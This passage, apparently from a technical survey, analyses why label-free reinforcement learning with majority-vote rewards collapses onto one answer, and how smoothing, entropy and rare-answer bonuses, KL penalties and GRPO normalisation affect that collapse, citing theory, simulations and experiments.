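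*CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) looks for agreement in reasoning as well as in answers. It links rollouts that share an answer, contain similar reasoning and have high confidence, then selects the most tightly connected set. A correct minority can be selected if it is cohesive enough and the wrong majority is loosely connected. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved on the untrained model by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for TTRL.

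The objection to rare answers is weaker on tasks with several valid solutions, where a rare answer is more likely to be right. *MS-TTRL* (2026) tracked the rarest valid solution in each group on three such tasks, using labels only for this measurement. Its own label-free method gave these solutions a positive advantage on average, while TTRL and TTRL-CoCoV (the method with the length reward) suppressed them.

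## How strong must a diversity term be, and where must it enter the update?

Researchers set the strength of most diversity terms, including RESTRAIN's weights, by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang instead calculate how strong a term must be. They take one problem in isolation, follow the average update to its answer probabilities, and work out where those probabilities settle.

The calculation gives two boundaries for the term's coefficient. They separate ranges with different stable outcomes, meaning outcomes the model returns to after a small disturbance. Below the lower boundary, every stable outcome has one dominant answer. Above the upper boundary, every stable outcome is spread over many answers. Between the boundaries, both kinds are stable, and the probabilities at the start of training determine which one the model reaches.

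### The boundaries for an agreement reward

The formulas are simplest for the agreement reward, which is the chance that another rollout gives the same answer. It is close to the reward in EMPO. The diversity term in this case is smoothing, which pulls all n possible answers towards equal probability. On average, the logit of an answer with probability p moves by

p(p − S) + c(1/n − p)

where S is the chance that two rollouts agree and c is the coefficient of the smoothing term.

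Suppose a problem has ten possible answers. The leading one has probability 0.30 and the other nine have 0.078 each, so S is 0.144. The reward raises the leader's logit by 0.047 and lowers each of the others by 0.005, which widens the gap by 0.052. Smoothing narrows the gap by c × (0.30 − 0.078), or 0.222c. The two effects balance at c = 0.23, so the lead shrinks only if c is larger than that.

For any leading probability M, with the other answers equally likely, the balance is at

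c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

| Leading answer's probability at the start | Coefficient needed to stop it taking over, with ten answers |
|---|---|
| Just above 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 or more | 0.28 |

The first and last rows are the two boundaries, 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)). With a coefficient of 0.20, which lies between them, a leading answer that starts at 0.20 falls to 0.10, while one that starts at 0.30 rises to 0.76.

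Prevention therefore takes the smallest coefficient at the start of training, when no answer has much of a lead. Waiting until one answer has half the probability nearly triples the coefficient needed. A weaker term can lower a dominant answer's probability but not end its dominance. At c = 0.15, for example, an answer that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.84 and stays there.

However, smoothing above the upper boundary leaves all ten answers at 10%, so the model can still produce the correct answer but is no more likely to produce it than any other.

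To test the formula, Hwang and Hwang had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answer 64 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro with a single letter, which let them compute the answer probabilities exactly. The formula predicts an upper boundary of 0.243 for groups of 16 rollouts. They started from a collapsed model and slowly raised the coefficient. The model stopped favoring its dominant answers at 0.243 in three of four runs and at 0.240 in the fourth. When they held the coefficient constant, this happened at lower values, possibly because the questions shared parameters.

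### The boundaries for a majority reward

A majority-vote reward requires a stronger diversity term, because an answer with only a small lead gets the full reward. With ten answers and 16 rollouts, the boundaries for smoothing are 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority vote, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward. With 64 rollouts, the majority-vote boundaries rise to 0.62 and 1.29. This increase is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that runs with more rollouts per problem collapsed sooner.

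If an entropy bonus on the answers replaces smoothing, the boundaries with 16 rollouts are 0.36 and 0.55. These values do not apply to the token entropy bonuses discussed earlier, because token entropy and answer entropy are different quantities.

In this theory, a higher sampling temperature changes how fast the model collapses, but not whether it does. Hwang and Hwang simulated 64 combinations of temperature, optimizer, reward and starting point, and 62 ended on the same answer as they would have otherwise.

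### How GRPO's division weakens a KL penalty

The boundaries so far assume that the program does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, but GRPO does. For a majority reward with majority share f, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). It is 0.48 when five of eight rollouts agree, 0.33 when seven do, and 0.17 when 31 of 32 do. GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss rather than to the reward, so as the rollouts converge on one answer, the division magnifies the reward but not the penalty.

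Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that, with large groups, dividing by the standard deviation in effect multiplies the KL coefficient β by that standard deviation. They also show that GRPO's penalty has the same gradient as a forward KL penalty. Their formula applies to the earlier two-answer problem, in which the reference model gives B a probability of 0.40 and A always earns the reward.

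| β | Final probability of B without the division | Final probability of B with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.000004 |

For small β, the division roughly squares B's final probability. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, A's final probability is above 99.8% even if the reference model gave B a much higher probability than A.

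The effect is limited in smaller groups because the standard deviation of a group with any disagreement is at least √(G − 1)/G, where G is the number of rollouts. The division therefore weakens the penalty at most threefold with eight rollouts and nearly sixfold with 32.

Smoothing also needs a larger coefficient when it stays outside the division. For the majority reward with ten answers and 16 rollouts, the lower boundary rises from 0.36 to 0.81 and the upper boundary from 0.77 to 1.59. In the single-letter test, the coefficient needed to release a collapsed model rose by factors of 1.89 and 2.13 with two random seeds, close to the predicted 2.07. For the agreement reward the predicted factor is 6.55, so a coefficient tuned for one reward may be far too weak for another. Hwang and Hwang roughly compare their results with TTRL's KL coefficient of 0.001, which is more than 300 times smaller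 than any lower boundary they computed for the majority reward.

Moving the KL penalty into the reward means that GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the penalty along with the original reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* treats this as a defect because the penalty's weight then varies between problems. The weight is multiplied by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of earning the reward. This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and 5.9 at p = 0.97. But the variation helps prevent collapse because it keeps the penalty in proportion to the reward.

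The optimizer can cause a similar mismatch. Hwang and Hwang trained a small network to choose among 256 ordered actions. When they included smoothing in the loss, the required coefficient varied by at most 9% across learning rates that differed by up to a factor of ten. When they applied smoothing as a separate step, the required coefficient rose in proportion to the learning rate.

### A bonus for rare answers, before and after the division

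The effect of placement is easiest to see with a bonus that depends only on how rare an answer is. If j of G rollouts give an answer, each of them receives

bonus = −c_b × log(j/G)

Suppose the leading answer appears k times and earns a majority reward of 1. If the bonus enters before the division, a rival answer that appears j times has the higher total when c_b × log(k/j) is greater than 1, or equivalently when

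k/j > e^(1/c_b)

At c_b = 0.6, the bonus can reverse the update only when the leading answer is more than 5.3 times as common as its rival. The most lopsided split short of unanimity is G − 1 rollouts to one, so the bonus can reverse the update near collapse only if c_b is greater than 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for eight rollouts.

The table shows a group in which seven rollouts end in 42 and one in 36, with c_b = 0.6.

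| | Each of the seven with 42 | The one with 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority reward | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| Advantage with no bonus | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Advantage, bonus added before the division | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Advantage, bonus added after the division | +0.23 | −1.62 |

When the bonus is added before the division, the two totals are close, at 1.08 and 1.25, but normalisation enlarges the difference and gives the lone rollout an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. A coefficient of 0.50 would have given it −2.65. When the same bonus is added after the division, it only softens the penalty, and reversing the penalty would take a coefficient of 1.55.

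A model whose answers are still varied needs a smaller bonus than that to keep them varied, so adding the bonus after the division creates two thresholds. Hwang and Hwang calculated both for problems on which one answer leads and the remaining rollouts all give different answers.

| Rollouts in the group | Before the division | After the division, to keep answers varied | After the division, to reverse a collapse |
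|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

To keep answers varied, a diversity term added after the division needs a coefficient 2.3 to 2.7 times as large as one added before it, or about three times as large if there are only ten possible answers. Reversing a collapse takes three to eight times as much. The single-letter test used two seeds for each of four group sizes. Every run that started with varied answers collapsed when the coefficient was 0.8 times its predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times.

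The bonus can also be too strong. Once c_b exceeds 1.44, even an answer that appears twice has a lower score before the division than one that appears once, and the model spreads its probability over answers that rarely repeat.

Even with a suitable coefficient, the bonus helps a correct answer only when that answer is much rarer than the most common one. In the earlier group, five rollouts ended in 42, two in 36 and one in 7. Adding the bonus before the division at c_b = 0.6 gives advantages of +0.61 for 42, −1.73 for 36 and +0.43 for 7. The correct answer, 36, does worse than under the plain majority reward, where its advantage is −1.29, because the bonus raises the rarer 7 above it.

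A program can keep the bonus and the reward in proportion by adding the bonus before the division, dividing both by the same number, or dropping the division. Du and colleagues use the first method in DARE. Hwang and Hwang prove that dividing both leaves the boundaries for smoothing unchanged, but their proof uses a typical value in place of each sampled group's standard deviation, which varies in practice. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies another diversity bonus inside the reward and finds that, in one setting, the division lowered the best answer's final share from 0.875 to 0.686. In a trained model with 9 billion parameters, the share settled at 0.695.

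A term inside the reward can also dominate the update when the main reward barely varies. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this in groups where every attempt fails, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences in a secondary reward. The rare-answer bonus avoids this problem in unanimous groups because all rollouts get the same bonus, but the novelty reward in EVOL-RL and the length reward in TTRL-CoCoV do not avoid it.

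### The experiment on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang then tested the bonus in ordinary label-free training, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B writing full solutions. They used labels to choose 128 problems from MATH-500 so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on about half. At each of 200 steps, they sampled eight solutions to each of 16 problems and rewarded the most common answer. They trained only LoRA adapters, a small set of added weights, and used no KL penalty.

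They measured the results with 32 new solutions per problem. A problem counted as collapsed if at least 95% of the solutions that gave an answer gave the same one. They excluded from the count problems that were close to unanimous at the start and those on which many solutions gave no answer.

| Training | Seeds | Collapsed problems | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 0% | 35.4% | 81.6% |
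| No bonus | 6 | 72.5% | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| c_b = 0.6, before the division | 6 | 0.6% | 36.5% | 71.0% |
| c_b = 0.6, after the division | 5 | 71.7% | 48.7% | 57.2% |
| c_b = 1.45, after the division | 3 | 13.0% | 40.4% | 70.8% |

Across all seeds at a coefficient of 0.6, at most 1.9% of problems had collapsed at the end of a run when the bonus was added before the division, compared with at least 62% when it was added after.

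Runs at other coefficients gave thresholds close to the predictions. With the term added before the division, all three runs at 0.45 collapsed, so the threshold lies between 0.45 and 0.6, around the predicted 0.51. With the term added after the division, two of three runs at 1.2 collapsed and the third was heading toward collapse. Of three runs at 1.8, two stayed varied and one stopped producing answers in the required format. One of three runs at 0.8 with the term added before the division failed in the same way, so a coefficient well above the threshold risks this format failure.

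The bonus preserved coverage but lowered single-response accuracy. Compared with training without it, pass@32 was 15 points higher and pass@1 nearly 12 points lower. In the two runs that kept the answer format, raising the coefficient to 0.8 increased pass@32 to 76.2% but cut pass@1 to 24.3%, well below the starting model's score. Solutions were also longer, averaging about 1,100 tokens at a coefficient of 0.6 compared with about 780 without the bonus.

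The last row of the table complicates the case for placing the bonus before the division. With a coefficient of 1.45 after the division, pass@32 was about the same as with 0.6 before it, and pass@1 was about four points higher. There were only three such runs, and the number of collapsed problems was still rising when they ended. But placement seems to matter mainly because it changes the coefficient a user needs, and there is little sign that placing the bonus before the division improves the trade-off.

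Hwang and Hwang also tested whether the extra correct answers were useful in practice. They used a process reward model, a separate model that scores the steps of a solution, to select one of 32 solutions to each problem. The selected solution was correct 56.9% of the time after training with the bonus at 0.6 and 52.6% after training without it. The starting model reached 60.3%, although its lead over the bonus runs could be due to chance. Neither kind of training would have helped a user who planned to sample many solutions and select one. These problems were unfavourable to majority voting by design, so results might be better on other sets.

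### Why equal treatment cannot correct a wrong majority

Smoothing, an entropy bonus on answers and the rare-answer bonus depend on how probable or frequent each answer is, not on which answer it is. The same is true of the majority and agreement rewards. Hwang and Hwang prove that, under the average update for a single problem, no combination of these terms and rewards can change how the answers rank by probability.

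Suppose a wrong answer starts at probability 0.60 and the correct one at 0.40. Under the average update, the correct answer can't overtake the wrong one, because it would first have to draw level. Two level answers are interchangeable, so the update would move them identically and they would stay level. The average update also determines their past path, so by the same reasoning they must always have been level, which contradicts their starting values.

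A diversity term of this kind can stop the correct answer from disappearing, which protects pass@k, but a majority vote over many responses would still return the wrong answer. The MATH-500 runs are roughly consistent with this. Training with the bonus at 0.6 corrected 14.7% of the initially wrong majorities, compared with 9.9% without the bonus, but it also made 16.6% of the initially correct majorities wrong, compared with 14.7% without it. The accuracy of a 32-response vote fell from 53.7% before training to 51.8% after.

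Changing which answer leads requires information about the content of the answers, such as a verifier's judgment or the confidence scores in DARE. TTRL-Guard's minority reward appears to use only vote counts, so Hwang and Hwang expect it to delay the leading answer's takeover without changing which answer wins.

### What the single-problem theory leaves out

Hwang and Hwang's theory leaves out the coupling between problems through shared parameters, which Ding's model includes. This coupling can reorder a problem's answers, and it affected Hwang and Hwang's tests. In the single-letter test, most questions ended up on the same letter, so each run is closer to one independent observation than to 64.

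The values for the majority reward and the rare-answer bonus assume that one answer leads and all the others are equally likely. They do not cover cases where two answers lead and the rest are rare, which is common on hard problems. The theory also models average updates and ignores random variation in the votes.

Responses without a final answer can make a diversity bonus ineffective. TTRL's published code gives them a reward of 0 and includes them in the group. If seven rollouts end in 42 and the eighth never finishes, the update raises the probability of 42 whatever the bonus's coefficient, because no rival answer can receive the bonus. Hwang and Hwang calculate that if 3% of responses lacked an answer, a bonus of 0.6 before the division could not displace an answer that already had more than about 96% of the remaining responses. In their runs, they left responses without an answer out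 of the group's statistics and gave them a small fixed penalty.

The theory is also limited to terms that pull towards equal probabilities. Hwang and Hwang list as an open problem a KL penalty towards a reference model that assigns unequal probabilities.

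## Why can a model end up giving one answer to every problem, and can a bonus stop it?

Some long runs end with the model giving the same answer to every problem. Sharpening alone would not cause this, because each problem has its own initial majority answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions with the majority reward. Accuracy improved at first and collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, and again answered 0. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so both responses earned the full reward.

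Shafayat and colleagues observed another case after long training on DAPO. By step 1,200, the model answered 1 to every prompt. They point out that a policy earns the maximum reward if it ignores the question and always gives the same answer. A policy that settles on a different answer for each problem also earns the maximum, so the reward alone can't explain why a model ends up with one answer for everything.

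### Small training sets stayed stable

The number of training problems matters. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority reward on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Every run used batches of 32 problems and lasted 600 steps, so models trained on smaller subsets saw each problem more often.

| Problems in the set | Average visits to each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
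| 512 | 38 | Reward rose, accuracy fell |
| 2,048 | 9 | Reward rose, accuracy fell |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward rose, accuracy fell |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward rose, accuracy fell |

Across three random seeds, every run on 512 problems collapsed and none of the runs on 32 did. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces a change in its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But the collapse could just as easily have caused the larger divergence.

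Wrong votes don't explain the difference either. He and colleagues also picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the pseudo-labels were correct, yet the model did not collapse and its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC improved.

Keeping the training set small protects a model's answers to other problems better than its answers to the training problems. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, agreement approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero in the run on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Nearly all of the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout that run, so converging on a wrong answer to each problem separately would be enough to produce that result.

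### A direction that all problems share

Ding explains the effect of dataset size through parameters that affect every problem. The simplest version has N problems with two possible answers, A and B. The logit of A on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only problem i, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could be a preference for a particular number or a bias towards one answer token. On average, each update changes the logit by

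(η/N) × F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

where η is the step size and F is the single-problem push derived earlier, p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The first term is the problem's own sharpening. It shrinks as N grows because each problem appears in fewer batches. The second term doesn't shrink, because it comes from v, which every problem in every batch helps to update. This is consistent with measurements by Wilson and colleagues in real models, where a problem's own gradient had a very small effect.

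If half the problems lean towards A and the other half lean equally towards B, their effects on v cancel. But votes are random, so v eventually drifts slightly towards one answer. Suppose the drift adds 0.1 to the logit of A on every problem.

| Leading answer's probability before the drift | Push on problems leaning to A | Push on problems leaning to B | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.058 | −0.037 | +0.011 |
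| 0.90 | +0.068 | −0.076 | −0.004 |

When the model's confidence is low, the drift strengthens the push towards A and weakens the push towards B, so v moves further towards A. When its confidence is high, the average push reverses the drift. With three rollouts per problem, the switch between these two behaviours happens when the leading answer has a probability of about 0.79.

Training is therefore a race. Sharpening eventually carries every problem past 0.79, where the shared drift stops growing, but this takes time proportional to N. Meanwhile the drift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. Dividing one rate by the other and adding up the growth shows that the drift is multiplied by e^Λ before the problems settle, with

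Λ = λ²N × log(F\*/F₀)

Here F₀ is the push at the start of training and F\* is the largest possible push, 0.096, which occurs at a probability of 0.79. If the random drift starts at size δ, it becomes large enough to overturn the problems leaning the other way when δ × e^Λ is roughly 1. The critical number of problems is therefore

N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ² × log(F\*/F₀))

Above this number, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. The number is lower when the shared effect is stronger or the model starts out less certain.

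This account fits the experiment by He and colleagues well. All their runs had 600 updates, so the shared drift had the same amount of time to grow in each. But with 32 problems the model had settled on its answers early, while with 16,384 it had seen most of the problems only once.

It also implies that no single number of problems is safe for every model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable when trained on 1,024 mathematics problems with the majority reward. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO where the base model agreed with itself most, about 5,800 problems, and saw no collapse in three epochs. The model started out more confident on those problems, which should raise the critical number. *Don't Peek at the Answer* also attributes collapse to shared parameters, but its claim that majority voting inevitably leads to the same answer for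 every input is too strong given these stable runs.

### What the simulations showed

Ding simulated this model with real sampling, votes and batches. The initial majority was correct on 80% of problems, and the two answers were equally common. With λ = 0.1 and leading answers at 62%, the critical number was about 536. Below that number, the reward rose and accuracy stayed near 80%, but above it the reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. The resemblance to the threshold of He and colleagues is a coincidence, because Ding chose λ rather than measuring it in a language model.

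The formula predicted how the critical number changed. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60, while raising the leading answer's initial probability from 54% to 75% increased it from 189 to 8,740. When the leading answers started with a probability of 80% or more, no problem's answer changed, even in runs ten times as long.

With three rollouts, GRPO had nearly the same threshold as REINFORCE. With 16, its threshold rose to 1,557 problems, because larger groups settle each problem sooner. He and colleagues found that collapse came earlier with more rollouts, but they trained on about 17,000 problems, which is probably far above the threshold for any group size. The stronger push from more rollouts would then only speed up the collapse.

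Shared parameters can also protect a model from collapsing to one answer. If learning to be confident on one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, it settles on those answers sooner. When Ding made this effect strong enough in simulations, no run collapsed with up to 32,768 problems.

### What the small Transformer showed

A real network has many shared directions, so Ding also trained small Transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to classify whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, the networks were 82% to 92% accurate. Ding then trained them with the majority reward in 924 runs, with 16 to 2,048 problems.

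One of the ordinary networks did not collapse in any of six runs with 16 problems, but it collapsed in all six with 512 or more. Its accuracy on new problems fell from 82% to about 50% in the runs that collapsed. Making the answers less certain at the start also made collapse more common.

The strongest evidence comes from a network that Ding altered to remove the shared direction. It computes its logit twice, the second time with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracts the second result. Swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer, so the subtraction keeps useful information but cancels any change that favours the same answer on every input. None of this network's 168 runs collapsed. Ding then added back an adjustable bias towards one answer. Once the bias was about as strong as a problem's effect on its own answer, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

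The theory was much less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Ding measured the shared effects in each network before the label-free training and used them in a simulation to predict whether it would collapse. The predictions were right for 71% of the combinations of network and training-set size, but always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. The simulation was better at ranking risk. Given one run that collapsed and one that didn't, it gave the first a higher risk about 87% of the time. Part of the error arose because the shared effects changed a lot during training in some of the altered networks. They changed much less in one network that started with almost no uncertain problems, yet it still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, and Ding did not establish why. The experiments support the mechanism, but they don't give a safe number of problems for a real model, and Ding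 did not test a pretrained language model.

### A bonus on the answers to a whole batch

If the danger is a drift towards one answer on every problem, a bonus can oppose that drift directly. Ding averages the probability of A over all the problems in a batch, calls the average p̄, and adds

β × H(p̄), where H(p̄) = −p̄ log p̄ − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)

This is the marginal entropy, the entropy of the answers pooled over different problems. The entropy bonuses discussed earlier apply within one problem, where they make the model less certain. The marginal entropy can be at its maximum while the model is completely certain about every problem, as in a batch of four:

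| Probability of A on the four problems | Average entropy within a problem | Marginal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus therefore doesn't slow ordinary sharpening while the batch is balanced. It acts only when p̄ moves away from one half.

The same idea was used earlier in image classification. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) adapted classifiers to unlabelled images by making each prediction certain while keeping the predictions varied over the whole set. Keeping them varied prevents the trivial solution in which every image gets the same label. Images could still end up in the wrong class, so Liang, Hu and Feng also added pseudo-labels.

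To stop the shared drift from growing, the bonus needs a weight above

β_c = F′ / (4 × [p(1 − p)]²)

where F′ is the rate at which the push changes with the logit. With three rollouts, β_c is 0.50 when the two answers are equally likely, 0.46 when the leading answer is at 60%, and zero at 79%. A weight above one half is therefore enough at any level of confidence.

The limit of one half applies to REINFORCE with three rollouts. GRPO's push is √2 times as large, so the same formula gives a limit of about 0.71 if the bonus stays outside the normalisation. With REINFORCE and five rollouts, β_c is 0.75 for evenly split problems. A user who copied one half into another training setup could easily set the bonus too low.

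In the simulations, the bonus worked as predicted. When its weight was 0.5 or more, no run with up to 8,192 problems collapsed, and accuracy stayed at about 78%, the level that sharpening alone would give. When its weight was 0.25, runs with 512 problems did not collapse, but runs with 8,192 did.

### Balanced answers can still be wrong

The bonus also stopped the Transformer from giving one answer to everything, but it did not save its accuracy. Ding tested it on an ordinary network that usually collapsed:

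| Weight of the bonus | Runs that collapsed to one answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.25 | 2 of 8 |
| 0.5, 1 or 2 | 0 of 24 |

In the runs where the bonus prevented collapse, the network was confident and gave both answers about equally often, but its accuracy on new problems was still close to chance. It had learned a rule unrelated to the task, and Ding found no simple input feature that matched its answers more than 58% of the time.

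This can happen because a network has shared directions other than the one that favours a single answer everywhere. For example, a change might push all inputs with an even first digit towards A and all those with an odd first digit towards B. The marginal entropy would stay at its maximum, so the bonus would not resist the change, but the network's answers would not depend on the sums. Drift grows along such a direction in the same way as before. In this network, the strongest of these other directions was about a third as strong as the one the bonus suppressed, but still more than 50 times as strong as a problem's average effect on itself.

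Ding concludes that a complete remedy would have to suppress every strong shared direction that doesn't agree with the model's current predictions. Even that remedy would preserve those predictions whether they were right or wrong.

Another approach is to weaken the shared direction at its source. Ding suggests standardising the answer format or freezing output biases, but did not test either on a language model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* has a similar aim and leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update. This seems well suited to the failure that Rahman and colleagues observed, because the model's reasoning was still sound and only its final answer had become fixed.

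The bonus has another drawback when the correct answers are unbalanced. If A is correct on 80% of a batch, a perfect model has a marginal entropy of 0.50, and the bonus rewards it for answering B more often. This mainly affects problems the model is still uncertain about, because the bonus's effect on a problem's logit is proportional to p(1 − p).

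## Does keeping diversity prevent collapse or only delay it?

Ding's bonus kept a network's answers balanced while its accuracy fell to chance, so diversity and accuracy should be assessed separately. Training can affect how varied a policy's samples are, whether they still include the correct answer, and how accurate the policy is. Even on a single problem, one of these can hold steady while another gets worse. In the made-up cases below, the correct answer is 36.

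| Probabilities of the answers | Answer entropy | Pass@16 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 at 0.60, 36 at 0.40 | 0.67 | nearly 100% | 40% |
| 42 at 0.99, 36 at 0.01 | 0.06 | 15% | 1% |
| 36 at 0.99, 42 at 0.01 | 0.06 | 100% | 99% |
| 42 and 7 at 0.50 each | 0.69 | 0% | 0% |
| Ten answers at 0.10 each, including 36 | 2.30 | 81% | 10% |

A policy that puts 99% of its probability on 42 is exactly as narrow as one that puts 99% on 36. A policy split between 42 and 7 is slightly more varied than the one in the top row but never produces the correct answer.

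A measure that preserves diversity delays collapse if training still reaches the same end state later, and prevents it if training ends in a different state. Distinguishing the two requires either a theory of the end states or a run that continues well past the point where training without the measure collapses.

### Tuning that slows the collapse

The main evidence for delay comes from He and colleagues, who varied one setting at a time while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k. These are the results for the majority reward:

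| Setting | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 or 0.8 | Pseudo-label accuracy became unstable early |
| | 1.0 | Steady early gains and a later decline |
| | 1.2 | Stable for longer, with a lower peak |
| Mini-batch size | 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| | 16 to 32 | More stable as the size grew |
| | 64, the whole batch | Most stable |
| Rollouts per problem | 32 | Collapse within 180 steps |
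| | 16 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| | 8 or fewer | Stable for one epoch |

He and colleagues then combined the settings that had kept training most stable and continued training, but the run still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that such settings affect when a run collapses but not whether it does, and the 40-step delay from their KL penalty fits that conclusion.

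The mini-batch result may partly reflect the number of parameter updates. Each step uses a batch of 64 problems, so a mini-batch size of 1 gives 64 updates per step, or 1,280 in 20 steps. If the longest run used the whole batch for each update, as the sweep results support, it made only about 1,000. He and colleagues attribute the early failure to stale rewards, because after the first update on a batch the votes no longer come from the current policy. They may be right, but a model that receives 64 times as many updates per step would probably sharpen in fewer steps even without stale rewards.

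For the probability reward and the two entropy rewards, a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse considerably, while 16 or more rollouts made it happen sooner. Training on self-certainty stayed stable at every number of rollouts but brought little improvement. At a temperature of 1.2, the model trained on self-certainty kept its entropy high but had lower benchmark scores than at 1.0.

Temperature, mini-batch size and number of rollouts all change how fast the reward sharpens the policy, but none of them counteracts the sharpening once an answer leads. The KL penalty does, but at the coefficient tested it was far too weak to preserve minority answers. He and colleagues did not test a reward for novelty, rare answers or pass@k, and their default runs had no entropy bonus. The collapse at 1,000 steps therefore shows that slowing the sharpening isn't enough, but it doesn't show what a strong opposing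 term would do.

He and colleagues also state that the model determines when collapse comes, rather than engineering choices. Their own figures make this too strong. On one model, the step of collapse moved from under 20 to about 1,000 as the settings changed, a factor of 50. Across seven models trained with a mini-batch size of 1, it ranged from 14 to 195, a factor of 14. (Collapse here means that fewer than 1% of the rewards matched those that true labels would have given.)

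Whether and when collapse happens also depends on the model. The seven models collapsed in roughly the same order when the researchers changed the settings, and those that lasted longer also gained more from training with labels. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions, did not collapse in its run. More than 80% of its rewards were correct throughout, while the figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200.

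### How a long delay can look like prevention

The argument that keeping diversity can prevent collapse depends on where training eventually settles. In Hwang and Hwang's theory for a single problem, the strength of a smoothing term determines which outcomes are stable. If the term is strong enough, the model does not collapse however long it trains, but if the term is too weak, the leading answer eventually takes over.

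It can take very long. In the earlier example with ten answers, a leading answer that starts at 0.30 takes over unless the smoothing coefficient is above 0.233. Following the average update from that starting point gives the time the leading answer needs to reach 0.50:

| Smoothing coefficient | Time to rise from 0.30 to 0.50, compared with no smoothing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 times as long |
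| 0.20 | 4.6 times as long |
| 0.23 | about 14 times as long |
| 0.24 | never |

If a researcher trained with smoothing for ten times as long as the unprotected model took to collapse, the leading answer would still be below 0.50 with a smoothing coefficient of either 0.23 or 0.24, even though one of these only delays collapse. A single stable run is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents collapse. Runs on both sides of a predicted threshold are much better evidence, and Hwang and Hwang's tests of the rare-answer bonus on MATH-500 provide some.

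### How long the stable runs lasted

Several studies continued training past the point where the unprotected model had failed in some sense, but they differ in what had failed.

| Study | Models | Training runs per setting | Length | Unprotected model by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and Hwang | One Qwen2.5-Math model | 3 to 6 | 200 steps | 72.5% of problems collapsed, accuracy above the start |
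| *Don't Peek at the Answer* | Qwen and Llama | Not reported | Up to ten epochs, about 580 steps | Accuracy near zero |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen and Llama | 5 | 30 or 60 epochs, about 1,900 steps on MATH-500 | Most problems degraded on the Llama model |

EVOL-RL also kept its answers diverse for longer than TTRL, whose run in the same comparison ended with equal pass@1 and pass@16 on AIME 2024. That comparison used two Qwen3 models, and the main TTRL-CoCoV results also come from a Qwen3 model, so both are weak evidence about other model families.

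OM-GRPO, the method in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update and adds no reward for variety. Each rollout's reward is its answer's share of the votes. The model also reads pairs of rollouts and gives a short answer for each pair, which also counts toward the vote.

When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with majority voting, the average number of distinct final answers per problem fell steadily towards one. With OM-GRPO, it stayed substantially higher and close to the level in training with labels, whether or not the vote included the pairwise comparisons. Training with labels is the right baseline because a model should give fewer different answers to problems it has learned to solve.

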